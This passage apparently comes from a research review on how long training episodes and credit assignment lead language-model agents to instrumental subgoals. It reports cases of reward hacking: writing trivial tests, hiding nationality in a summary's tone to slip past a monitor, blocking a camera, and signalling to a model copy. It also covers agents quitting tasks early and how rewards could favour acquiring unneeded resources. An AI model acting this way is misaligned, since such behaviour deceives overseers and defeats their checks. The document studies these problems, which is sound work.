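In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The reward for the second step depended on how many of those tests the code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned high rewards, but its code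 did badly on a separate set of good tests.

Writing easy tests is an instrumental subgoal because it adds no reward at that step but raises the reward at the next one, when the model writes code. With MONA, the code-writing reward didn't reinforce the test-writing step, and the model didn't learn to write easy tests, although it tried this during training. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the separate tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it learned in subtle ways.

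In the second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to accept it, seeing only the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

Ordinary training led the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, the model described the profession as generally stable. For an English teacher with identical finances, it stressed how little income was left and suggested further checks. The monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the model made better decisions than it could have without knowing the nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as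 is possible without that information, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. These results come from five runs of each method.

The first two experiments had only two steps, so the credit horizon was either one step or two. The third experiment studied longer sequences in a simple grid world, with no language model. An agent earned one point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera watching the hole then ended the episode. The agent lost 0.01 points per step. It could score twice by first pushing one block in front of the camera, then putting both blocks into the hole. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the training method took into account. The agent learned to block the camera when this horizon was long enough, but not when it was one step.

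An agent with a one-step horizon still needs an incentive to walk towards the block, so the researchers added a reward for how promising each move looked, based on an agent that did the task properly. When they made this guidance less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with very noisy guidance, some horizons that were long enough for the task were still too short for the trick.

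These experiments separate the credit horizon from episode length more cleanly than any of the training studies described so far. The model took the same number of steps in each language experiment, but it learned to prepare for a later step only when the reward from that step was credited to the preparation. This supports the view that long episodes are risky largely because of how training assigns credit within them. However, two steps is a very short task, and the grid world results may not apply to a language model that works for hours.

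MONA also fails if the approval depends on outcomes. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers scored each rewritten application by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result. The model learned to signal nationality to the copy. The approval has to reflect whether a step seems sensible to the overseer before its outcome is known, so MONA can't use automatic scores that come from running an episode to the end.

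MONA doesn't prevent a bad action that is rewarded immediately. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. MONA also doesn't remove bad habits that a model acquired elsewhere, since it only takes away the incentive that reinforcement learning would add. Its main drawback is weaker performance. A model trained this way won't learn a good plan if its overseers can't recognize it as good, such as the move that baffled experts when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The researchers judged this loss too great for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead.

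## From late 2025: agents that track and ration a budget

In *MONA*'s programming experiment, ordinary training taught a model to write easy tests because they raised its reward at the next step. Saving part of a budget can also raise later reward. An agent that makes fewer searches on one question has more left for a harder one later, and if the reward depends on both answers, training can reinforce saving searches early. From late 2025, developers and researchers described agents with budget-aware behavior, meaning that they acted differently depending on how many tokens or tool calls they had left. Long training episodes might select for this behavior.

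### When saving pays

Suppose a model must solve two subproblems with a total of 10 tool calls. A call on the easy one solves it with probability 0.5, and a call on the hard one solves it with probability 0.1. The model doesn't find out whether it has solved either until a test checks both at the end. If it makes k calls on the easy subproblem and the rest on the hard one, it solves both with probability (1 − 0.5ᵏ) × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ).

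| Calls on the easy one | Calls on the hard one | Solves the easy one | Solves the hard one | Solves both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 88% | 52% | 46% |
| 5 | 5 | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| 7 | 3 | 99% | 27% | 27% |

A fourth call on the easy subproblem would improve the chance of solving it, but using that call on the hard one adds more to the chance of overall success. If the model tries these three splits equally often, the 3–7 split accounts for 41% of its successes and the 7–3 split for 24%. Rewarding the final result therefore makes the 3–7 split more common, even though nobody intended to reward thrift. This happens only if the credit horizon reaches from the final test back to the early calls.

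Saving calls depends more on how scarce they are than on how long the task is. With 100 calls, an even split succeeds 99.5% of the time and a 70–30 split succeeds 96% of the time, so training barely rewards one over the other. Saving also depends on whether the model can see when it has solved a subproblem. If it could see this immediately, it could move on and would succeed 56% of the time without planning how to divide its calls.

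A model always trained with a limit of 10 calls could also learn to make three calls on anything that looks easy, without tracking how many it has left. Experiments that change the limit, or what the model is told about it, therefore reveal more about whether the model tracks its budget than a good score under one fixed limit does.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 near its limit

A well-known example in a commercial model is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025), Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, called it the first model the company had seen that was aware of its own context limit.

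As a session approached its context limit, Sonnet 4.5 summarized its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it judged that it was nearly out of tokens, even if plenty remained. Cognition called this "context anxiety", though the evidence is only about the model's behavior. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Telling it at the start of the prompt not to wrap up early wasn't enough, so the engineers repeated the reminder at the end.

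Cognition then got better results by enabling a context window of one million tokens but capping actual use at 200,000. With this setup, Sonnet 4.5 behaved normally. This suggests that the hurry depended on the model's estimate of its context limit, not just on how much text had accumulated. Cognition gave no figures for the effect.

Cognition hadn't trained Sonnet 4.5, but guessed that training had produced some of this behavior. The model ran more commands in parallel early in a session and became more cautious near the limit, which suggested to Cognition that it had learned to anticipate how many tokens its commands would use.

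Anthropic's developer documentation supports part of it. According to the *Context windows* page, Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 receive their total token budget at the start of a conversation and an update after each tool call. An update might report that the model has used 35,000 of its 200,000 tokens and has 165,000 left. The page states that Claude "is trained to use this context precisely" and to persist until the very end of a task. Anthropic had also advertised this tracking as a built-in ability of Sonnet 4.5 in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. With the larger window enabled, the model is told it has one million tokens, which probably explains why Cognition's trick worked.

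So Anthropic trained the model to use information about its budget, but the stated aim was almost the opposite of the behavior Cognition saw. The documentation doesn't describe the method, the length of the training episodes, or the reward for an attempt that used up its budget. If such attempts received no reward, reinforcement learning could have favored finishing early. The model could also have learned from written examples to respond to the count, and then responded too strongly, in which case its behavior would be little evidence about the effects of long episodes. Neither possibility explains why its estimates were wrong.

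An engineer at Anthropic reported that summarizing the earlier conversation wasn't enough to stop Sonnet 4.5 from hurrying, so the software had to hand the work to a new agent with an empty context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when engineers ran the same software with the later Opus 4.5, the hurrying was gone and the restarts had become "dead weight". The difference must therefore have come from the model, but the comparison can't show which part of its training was responsible.

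By 2026, customers could ask for this kind of pacing. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance for a whole task, with a running countdown that only the model sees. The allowance is a hint, and the model may exceed it when stopping halfway through an action would do more harm than finishing. If the allowance is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, the model may refuse the task, cut it down, or stop early. Anthropic also warns that a customer's software can mistakenly report too small a remainder. The model then follows the wrong figure, as in Cognition's sessions, and finishes sooner than necessary.

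A firm spending limit still has to come from outside the model. Anthropic's example of what can happen without one is an unattended agent that retries an unreliable test until morning (Avilla, 2026, *Budgets*). Anthropic's platform can pause a session when its cost reaches a cap.

### Several problems in one episode

The training behind Sonnet 4.5 isn't public, but other projects have published theirs. *R-HORIZON* (2025) links math problems into chains, much as *h1* did, and counts a chain as correct only if every answer in it is right. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems but only 24.6% of chains of five. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 51% of those chains.

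The models had trouble partly because they tended to spend more tokens on the early problems in a chain. Even DeepSeek-R1 didn't leave a sensible share for the later ones. The models also often stopped after answering only some of the problems.

The researchers then trained copies of R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, either on single problems or on chains built from the same collection. By default, the reward depended only on the last answer. The table gives average scores on four sets of math problems. The test chains had two problems each in three of the sets and eight each in the fourth.

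| Training | Single problems | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 20.1% |
| Single problems | 74.3% | 21.3% |
| Chains of two | 76.1% | 36.5% |
| Chains of four | 73.7% | 43.2% |
| Mixture of one to four | 72.8% | 43.1% |

Training on single problems hardly helped with chains. When the model faced several problems, training on chains led to shorter responses and a better division of tokens among the problems than training on single problems did. Mixing chain lengths worked well in *R-HORIZON*, although it had failed badly in *h1*. *R-HORIZON* started from a model that was already good at long reasoning and left out chains that the model had little chance of solving, which may explain the difference.

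Since the copies started from the same model, this is evidence that episodes with several problems can favor better allocation. But the reward didn't penalize length, and the researchers set the limit at 40,000 tokens to avoid cutting off any responses, so the pressure to be concise probably came from the mistakes the model made in long responses. In tests on long chains, the 7-billion-parameter model's errors tended to appear 4,000 to 6,000 tokens into a response, so using too many tokens on an early problem could lead to errors on later ones. The model may have learned to reason more concisely without learning to track a budget.

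### A limit that tightens during training

In *ContextBudget*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave an agent several unrelated questions at once and had it search Wikipedia for the answers while its limited context filled up with search results. Before each new result loaded, the agent was told how much room it had left and how long the result was, but not what it contained. It could keep its history as it was, merge some earlier parts into a summary, or merge everything. A summary frees up room but may lose a fact that the agent needs later.

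The reward measured how closely the answers matched the correct ones, and it fell to zero if the context ever exceeded the limit. During training, the limit tightened from 8,000 tokens to 4,000. Every training task had two questions, but the tests had up to 32. Each question was worth up to one point, and the figures below are for a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,000 tokens:

| | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions | 32 questions |
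|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before reinforcement learning | 0.69 | 1.70 | 1.18 | 0.31 |
| Score after | 0.91 | 2.79 | 4.01 | 2.94 |
| Summaries per task after | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

A score of 2.94 out of 32 is still poor, and it is lower than the score with half as many questions. But training improved the agent's scores at every length, and the agent summarized more often when it had more to fit in. When Wu and colleagues hid how much room remained, scores fell. Giving the same information to an agent that couldn't summarize helped little. The trained agent was therefore using the information to decide what to do, rather than following a fixed habit.

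They also compared the tightening limit with a fixed limit of 8,000 tokens. Training with the fixed limit gave a slightly better score on two questions (0.97), but only 1.39 on sixteen and 1.32 on thirty-two. The training tasks had two questions in both cases, so the tightening limit's large advantage on longer tests came from reducing the available space rather than adding questions.

Scarcity alone wasn't enough, however. The worst schedule chose randomly between limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues got better results when they varied their turn limit from task to task, so the right schedule may depend on the resource or on how hard the task is to learn.

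### Estimating what the task still needs

To divide a budget well, an agent needs to know roughly how much of it the rest of the task will use. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can estimate this in *BAGEN*, by recording complete attempts and replaying them to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, the model had to give a range for the tokens or other resources it still needed, or say that success was impossible. They tested five models on four kinds of task: solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions that required searching, fixing software bugs, and managing a simulated warehouse.

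In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On attempts that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most warnings of failure came in the last fifth of the budget. Models that were better at a task weren't reliably better at estimating its cost. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 71.9% of the software bugs, but its estimated ranges contained the true cost only 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant fixed 57.8%, and its ranges contained the true cost 44.3% of the time.

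In Cognition's sessions, by contrast, Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how much context it had left, so it stopped too early. A model that underestimates how much work is left may instead continue an attempt that can't succeed, which is a form of over-persistence.

Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each attempt as soon as the model called success impossible would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts, depending on the model, and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When asked, the models could often recognize that an attempt would fail, even though the original attempts had continued.

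They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates for the box puzzle. Before training, 25.5% of its judgments about whether an attempt could succeed were correct. Imitating examples raised this to about 90%, without any reinforcement learning. The model was worse at estimating ranges, which contained the true figure 10.5% of the time at first and 47% after training on examples followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely, because the model either called every attempt impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

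The skill also didn't carry over well. When Lin and colleagues tested the trained models on a different task, the models earned only 17% to 36% of their reward on the original one. A model that learns to budget for a puzzle may therefore learn little about budgeting for other work. These were small models, though, and they learned to estimate costs but not to change course in response.

### Pacing from a prompt

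Some budget-aware behavior needs no new training. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Budget Tracker, which gives search agents a short guide to using their budget and, after each tool result, a count of the calls used and remaining. With up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question, it raised accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard web search questions, from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. These gains are small, but the tracker also helped on average on the paper's two other question sets, and with a third model.

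Without the tracker, Gemini used only about 14 of its 100 searches on average, often stopping because it judged its answer good enough or judged that it was stuck. With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, it scored 12.8%, about the same as it scored without the tracker at ten times that limit.

The comparison at equal limits is less clear evidence of thrift. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, but average searches also rose from 7.9 to 8.5 and page visits from 0.6 to 1.1. Part of the gain may therefore have come from using more of the allowance rather than saving it for the right moment. A prompt-only result also doesn't rule out an effect of training, because the prompt may bring out something the models learned earlier.

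Reinforcement learning can also weaken pacing. In *Interoception*, a 2026 Stanford student report, Singh trained Qwen3-4B on the Countdown number puzzle with a different time budget for each problem. A simulated clock converted tokens into seconds, and after every 128 tokens the model received a message giving the elapsed and remaining time. Singh measured pacing by the correlation between the budget and the time at which the model answered. A value near 1 means the model took longer when it had more time, and a value near 0 means the budget made no consistent difference.

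| Reward | Correct answers | Correlation with budget |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15% | 0.79 |
| Correctness only | 55% | −0.01 |
| Correctness, reduced for late answers | 41% | 0.16 |
| Correctness plus a small timing bonus | 50% | −0.06 |
| Correctness plus a larger timing bonus | 17% | 0.90 |

Before this training, the model paced itself well but was bad at the puzzle. Rewarding only correct answers made it much better at the puzzle but removed the pacing. On one problem with a budget of 9.9 seconds, the original model answered after 14.3 seconds and the trained one after 39.5. The trained model gave no answer on 42% of problems. Singh tried several other rewards and schedules, but none produced both high accuracy and good pacing.

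This happened because more time helps on Countdown, and a correct answer earned the same reward however late it came. Singh had deliberately switched off the hard cutoff at the time budget, so the model could keep working past it. In *ContextBudget*, an agent that exceeded the limit lost its entire reward, and the agent learned to manage its space. An outcome reward can teach rationing if running out makes the outcome worse, but it gives a model no reason to respect a limit that has no effect on the score.

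The student report covers one small model and one puzzle, with a single run for most settings. The run that rewarded only correctness used a different prompt from the test of the original model. But the run with a small timing bonus lost its pacing too, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the whole loss. The original model had already been trained to follow instructions, so its pacing may not have come from pretraining alone.

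### Obeying, rationing and acquiring

Budget-aware behaviors include some with very different implications for safety. An agent may obey a stated limit, for example by finishing when told that its allowance is nearly gone. It may ration a scarce resource by holding some back for a later part of the task. It may also acquire more than the task needs, for example by raising its own token limit or taking processor time from other programs without having a use for the extra.

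Models have obeyed stated limits, though not reliably. Singh's original model mostly kept pace with its budget, and Anthropic's newer models adjust to a countdown that they are allowed to exceed. *ContextBudget* provides the clearest case of rationing, since its agent adjusted its use of context space to how much remained and did worse without that information. *R-HORIZON* shows better allocation among problems, but not that the model tracked how much it had left.

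None of this work shows an agent acquiring more than it needed, and in most of it the agent had no way to. The agents in *ContextBudget* could use their space better but couldn't enlarge it. Singh's trained model overran its time budget but did nothing to get a larger one. In *BAGEN*'s warehouse task, an agent could draw on credit, but Lin and colleagues scored its estimates, not whether it borrowed too much. Other researchers have tested models for resource-seeking directly.

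The example with two subproblems suggests how rationing a budget is related to acquiring more of it. Suppose the model could use one of its 10 calls to obtain 10 more. With the resulting 19, it could use 5 on the easy subproblem and 14 on the hard one, raising its chance of success from 46% to 75%. An outcome reward would favor doing this, whether or not the developers had meant to allow it. With 100 calls, the model can already succeed 99.9% of the time, so another thousand would be almost useless. But if obtaining them carried no penalty, a model that always took them would score as well as one that took only what it needed, so the reward wouldn't discourage taking unneeded calls.

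## From late 2025: plans, notes and tests that agents write for themselves

Agents also use part of their budget to write text that isn't part of the finished work. A coding agent may write a task list before it starts, keep notes as it goes, and write tests that nobody asked for. These look like instrumental subgoals that an observer can read, which would make them unusually direct evidence of planning. But a model may write a plan only because plans came first in the transcripts it learned from, and then not use it.

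### One bug fix, step by step

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1 fixed a bug in nanops.py. The model opened the file, wrote a test that reproduced the bug, ran it, and edited the file. It then wrote and ran a broader test, edited the file again to handle corner cases, reran the test, and submitted. This order came from the agent's instructions. The agent could instead have written its own task list: find the bug, reproduce it, fix it, check the fix.

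A researcher could check whether the list matters by deleting "reproduce it" just after the agent writes it. If the agent still writes the test, something other than the list led to it. The researcher could also tick off an unfinished item and see whether the agent skips it. To check whether the test matters, the researcher could change its output to point to a different function and see whether the agent edits that function. The second edit in the real run is already fairly good evidence that test output affects the agent's edits, because it came after the broader test and dealt with corner cases. Replacing that test's output with a clean pass would show whether the agent would have made the edit anyway.

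*Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies the same logic to checklists and similar structures. If a model's decision relies on a checklist, changing the checklist should change the decision. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) ran such a test on math problems, where the model writes a short "preplan" before its plan. Swapping in the preplan from another problem cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 97.2% to 46.8%, so the model clearly used the text. But replacing the preplan with an empty placeholder only cut accuracy to 94.2%, which suggests that a model can depend heavily on a plan even when the plan hardly helps it.

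### Plans and lists in longer tasks

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how a plan affects a model's internal activity. Their agents, based on Llama-3.1-70B, did household chores in the text game ALFWorld, and the researchers prompted them for a step-by-step plan before the second action. The researchers then gave the model the same history with and without the planning exchange and compared its internal activity just before each action. The average difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second (0 means no difference).

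This doesn't show that the model forgot the plan. The two histories differ in length, and after one action both contain the agent's own thoughts, which may repeat parts of the plan. In Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it acts, the difference grew over time instead.

A separate test removed old messages from the agent's context. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, but in only 22.0% with just the instructions and the four latest messages. When the agent also kept its plan, it succeeded in 20.7%, so the plan did not make up for the missing history.

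*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested such records in simulated office projects. A user asked for steps out of order, canceled some, and mentioned others that the agent had already finished. In one episode, the user brought up an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The agent replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and repeated it.

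Without reasoning before each turn, Qwen3-235B handled every step correctly in 38% of episodes when it had only the transcript and in 55% when it also had an accurate checklist. The rate was 84% when software spelled out at each turn what the checklist implied, and 98% when software also blocked actions that broke the rules. A ledger that the agent kept itself worked better than the accurate checklist, although nothing verified the ledger.

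The ledger may have done better because updating it makes the model work out the current state just before it needs it. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly finds that when agents imagine the results of their actions, much of the benefit comes from restating what they already know. If restating is what helps, a self-written list can keep an agent on course even if it contains very little planning. On another benchmark, though, where the agent had to recognize a cue in ordinary text, the checklist did better than the ledger.

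### Unprompted notes in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In those experiments, researchers prompted agents to write the plan or the ledger, but Cognition saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 write notes without being asked. The model often created files such as SUMMARY.md and CHANGELOG.md, both for the user and for its own later use, and did so more often when it was near its context limit. Cognition took this as a sign that training had taught the model to store information outside its context.

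The notes weren't good enough to replace Cognition's own memory software. They sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and performance fell when the engineers relied on them alone. In some sessions, the model used more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem.

Sonnet 4.5 also wrote short scripts and tests to check its work. While editing a web app, for example, it fetched the page's HTML to confirm that the app behaved correctly. Cognition found that this generally made long tasks more reliable, but gave no counts. It also saw some odd workarounds. In one case, two local servers tried to use the same port, and the model wrote an overcomplicated script instead of shutting one down.

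Whether notes help probably depends on what they contain. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes agents that save images and written procedures as files. Disabling the procedures lowered the scores of both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Astra's fell more sharply. As part of a study with 11,700 runs, *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a scratchpad or a tool for tracking hypotheses. Neither tool changed the agents' behavior much. The agents mostly filled the scratchpad with reasoning they would have written anyway, and they rarely tracked several competing hypotheses. A saved procedure can restore information the model has lost, while the scratchpad mostly repeated what was already in its context.

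### Agents that write tests and agents that don't

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, counted the test files that six models wrote while attempting the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
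| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and still came close to the top. When agents did write test files, they ran them an average of 6.5 times on bugs they failed to fix and 4.8 times on bugs they fixed. Using test runs to measure diligence would therefore rate the failed attempts higher. Many of the files were also more useful for inspecting the program than for testing it. On bugs that Claude Opus 4.5 fixed, its test files averaged about 20 statements that printed a value and 5 that checked one.

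The researchers then changed the prompts for four of the models. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it started doing so on 93% of the tasks and used 20% more output tokens, but fixed 359 bugs, the same number as before. With the same request, Gemini 3 Pro fixed 366 instead of 371. When they asked Kimi K2 Thinking not to write tests, it fixed 304 instead of 317 but used 49% fewer input tokens. DeepSeek, also asked not to write tests, fixed 291 instead of 300 and used 33% fewer input tokens.

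None of these changes in bugs fixed is statistically significant, but the results don't show that tests are useless. For Kimi, they are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or make quick checks without creating a file, and they needed tests less because they could usually revise a bad edit. If a test neither helps nor hurts much and the reward ignores the resources it uses, training puts little pressure on agents to drop the habit, wherever it came from.

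### Training a planner and an executor

Cognition could only guess how training had shaped Sonnet 4.5. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *HiMAC*, trained a model to write plans and follow them. As planner, the model turns the task into a list of subgoals called a blueprint. As executor, the same model works through the list and writes a marker when it considers a subgoal complete. The model therefore writes its own milestones, which in BEACON were chosen by the developers.

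Training alternates between the roles. First, the planner writes several blueprints for the same task, the executor tries each one once, and the update strengthens the blueprints that led to higher rewards. Then the executor makes several attempts with the best blueprint, and the update strengthens its more successful actions. The researchers also trained versions of their 7-billion-parameter agent with parts of the method changed:

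| Version | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Executor trains on a random blueprint, not the best one | 89.7% | 81.5% |
| Fixed number of steps for each subgoal | 88.2% | 79.8% |
| Both roles trained at once | 85.3% | 74.8% |
| No blueprint, ordinary GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |

Removing the blueprint hurt performance the most, but that version also lost the alternating phases and the separate credit for planning and acting, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the plan alone. GiGPO, which assigns credit more finely than GRPO but has no planner, reached up to 90.8% on ALFWorld and 75.2% on WebShop. Most of the improvement over GRPO on ALFWorld evidently doesn't require a written plan. None of these versions was tested with an unrelated blueprint, which would have shown how closely the executor follows the blueprint it is given.

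Late in training, a blueprint for putting a candle in the toilet ended with a step to look around and confirm the result. Jin and colleagues call this self-checking emergent, but they give only one example and don't show that it raised the success rate. The WebShop episodes lasted at most 15 steps, so a method built around written plans can do well without very long training episodes.

### Where the habits come from

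An agent may write a plan or test simply because the prompt asked for it. The standard prompt in the study by Chen and colleagues recommended testing edge cases, and Liu and colleagues' prompt spelled out all four phases of a bug fix. When Liu and colleagues removed those phases from the prompt, Devstral-small, a coding model, still mostly followed them, while DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from reading the code to editing it. Every model got the same prompt, so this difference in habits presumably comes from training. All four models in the study fixed fewer bugs without the plan in the prompt.

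Developers can also teach the habit directly. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, the Chinese company MiniMax turned contributions to software projects into several kinds of training task, including writing tests. That may help explain why M2 wrote test files for nearly every bug. MiniMax says that a later model, M2.5, tends to write a specification before coding and that this tendency "emerged during training", which could refer to either reinforcement learning or imitation.

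Researchers usually can't trace such habits further, because they don't know what was in a commercial model's pretraining data. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2026) avoids this problem by training models from scratch on artificial crafting tasks. The model has to combine items by rules it learned in pretraining until it makes a target item, such as a "starquench vial". Some pretraining examples contained careful planning, which works backward from the target to something the model can make immediately, while others showed items simply being picked from the inventory.

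Models that learned to write out the plan succeeded on long tasks 45.8 percentage points more often than models that learned to predict actions directly. The models also needed examples of long tasks. After pretraining only on tasks of one to five steps, a model solved 93% of new tasks of that length in at least one of eight tries, but fewer than 1% of tasks with six to eight steps and none of the longer ones. Adding 5% of the available six- to eight-step examples raised its success at that length to 52%.

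Men and colleagues then applied GRPO with a reward for the final result only. They varied both the quality of the pretraining examples and the length of the reinforcement learning tasks. The table gives average success across short, medium and long test tasks:

| Planning patterns in pretraining | Before GRPO | GRPO on 1–5 steps | GRPO on 6–8 steps | GRPO on 9 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
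| All careful | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Half careful | 26.1% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| One third careful | 15.2% | 22.6% | 14.9% | 13.6% |

When every pretraining pattern was careful, there was no better pattern for GRPO to reinforce. When half were careless, GRPO made the careful ones more common, and the length of the training tasks mattered little. When two thirds were careless, only training on short tasks helped, because a single reward at the end of a longer attempt no longer gave a usable signal. In that case, training the model to match a good teacher's word choices throughout its own attempts raised the average to about 34%, regardless of task length. Reinforcement learning also made the model's reasoning longer or shorter, depending on which pretraining patterns worked better.

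This is rare evidence about training length, since each row starts from the same pretrained model. It suggests that reinforcement learning selects among ways of planning that a model already has, and that longer episodes don't necessarily make this selection stronger. But longer tasks also produced fewer successes to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. The recipes never changed and the attempts ended after at most 20 steps, so the tasks required little of the reorienting that Soares described. Large commercial models also have far more varied habits from pretraining.

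### When a subgoal replaces the goal

Liu and colleagues found some bugs that models fixed only without the plan. In the cases they inspected, the plan required the model to reproduce the bug first, and the model wrote an incorrect test. It then kept revising its fix, which looked like persistence, but it was trying to pass the incorrect test and never did. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct fix, though it may have seen the published solution in training.

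A test can also be too easy to pass. In the DeepChem example, an agent might check only that deleting a row returns a dataset rather than an error. That test passes even though DeepChem still reports ten rows, so the agent could mark the item on its list as done without fixing the bug. Chen and colleagues found that between 15% and 20% of the checks in agent-written tests, depending on the model, tested only basics such as whether a value existed or had the right type. More than half required an exact value, which is stricter, but the value the agent expects may itself be wrong.

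Whether training corrects this depends on which tests determine the reward. A hidden test, like the one in the DeepChem training, would score the agent's unfinished fix 0, so training would tend to remove the mistake. If the reward comes from the model's own tests, as in *MONA*'s programming experiment, training can instead reinforce writing weak tests as a strategy, though the test file could look the same in both cases.

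### What the artifacts can prove

A plan or test file shows only that a model can produce one. If altering the file changes the model's next action, the model is using it. Evidence of goal pursuit also requires that the agent treat the file as a means, writing it when it would help and abandoning it when it gets in the way. GPT-5 mini came fairly close to this in the study by Liu and colleagues. It often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs, where the report already contained enough information to find the fault, and wrote one more often on hard bugs. However, a learned rule of testing whatever looks difficult would produce the same pattern.

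A harder case would be an agent whose own test contradicts the user's bug report. An agent that is trying to fix the bug should notice the conflict and correct the test, while one that has only learned to make tests pass would keep changing the code. Giving this case to copies of a model trained on short and long episodes would show whether longer episodes strengthen pursuit of the goal or only the habits that usually accompany it.

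## 2026: training on tasks that last hours

An attempt at the DeepChem bug could last 40 turns, or 80 late in training. Trying to reproduce a machine learning paper from its text may take an agent several hundred turns and about 12 hours, much of it spent running experiments. *KLong* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026) trained an openly available model on this task. Episodes this long create engineering problems that barely arise when an attempt takes minutes, and some of the solutions affect which behavior the final reward can reinforce.

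### Attempts that finish at different times

Suppose eight machines each run one attempt at a task. Seven attempts finish in an hour and the eighth takes six hours. If developers wait for all eight before updating the model, the machines are in use for only 13 of the 48 available machine-hours. Developers can avoid this waste by starting new attempts on the free machines and updating the model with whichever attempts have finished. But the model changes while the six-hour attempt is still running, so by the time that attempt finishes, it contains choices made by an outdated version.

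The update can allow for this by comparing the two versions' probabilities for each token:

r = probability under the current model / probability under the version that wrote the token

If the old version gave a token in a successful attempt a probability of 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.30, r is 1.5. A common rule stops reinforcing such a token once r passes a limit, such as 1.2. This keeps old attempts from changing the model too much, but the model also learns less from an attempt that took hours to produce. CANOPY, the method that led the AppWorld ranking, learns only from attempts by the current version, which slows training when every update has to wait for the slowest attempt.

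Liu and colleagues ran into the opposite problem. They stopped attempts after a fixed time, initially two hours, so most needed grading at the same time, and the machines that ran the agent sat idle. To keep the machines busy, the researchers started the next round's attempts during grading and continued the unfinished ones after updating the model. An older version of the model therefore produced the first part of those attempts, and a newer version produced the rest. Their formula limits r, but they don't explain how they treated these mixed attempts.

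### Training across summaries

Several hundred turns also overflow the model's context window. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has its Composer model pause when it nears the limit, summarize its context and continue from the summary. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) explains that Cursor made these summaries part of reinforcement learning, so that the model can learn from attempts much longer than its context window.

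Suppose an attempt has three stretches of work, with a summary after each of the first two. If the first summary leaves out the command that runs the project's tests, the third stretch is more likely to fail. A final reward that covers the whole chain can therefore reinforce writing summaries that keep the information later stretches need. Training on each stretch as a separate episode, rewarded only for its own result, would not reinforce good summaries in this way.

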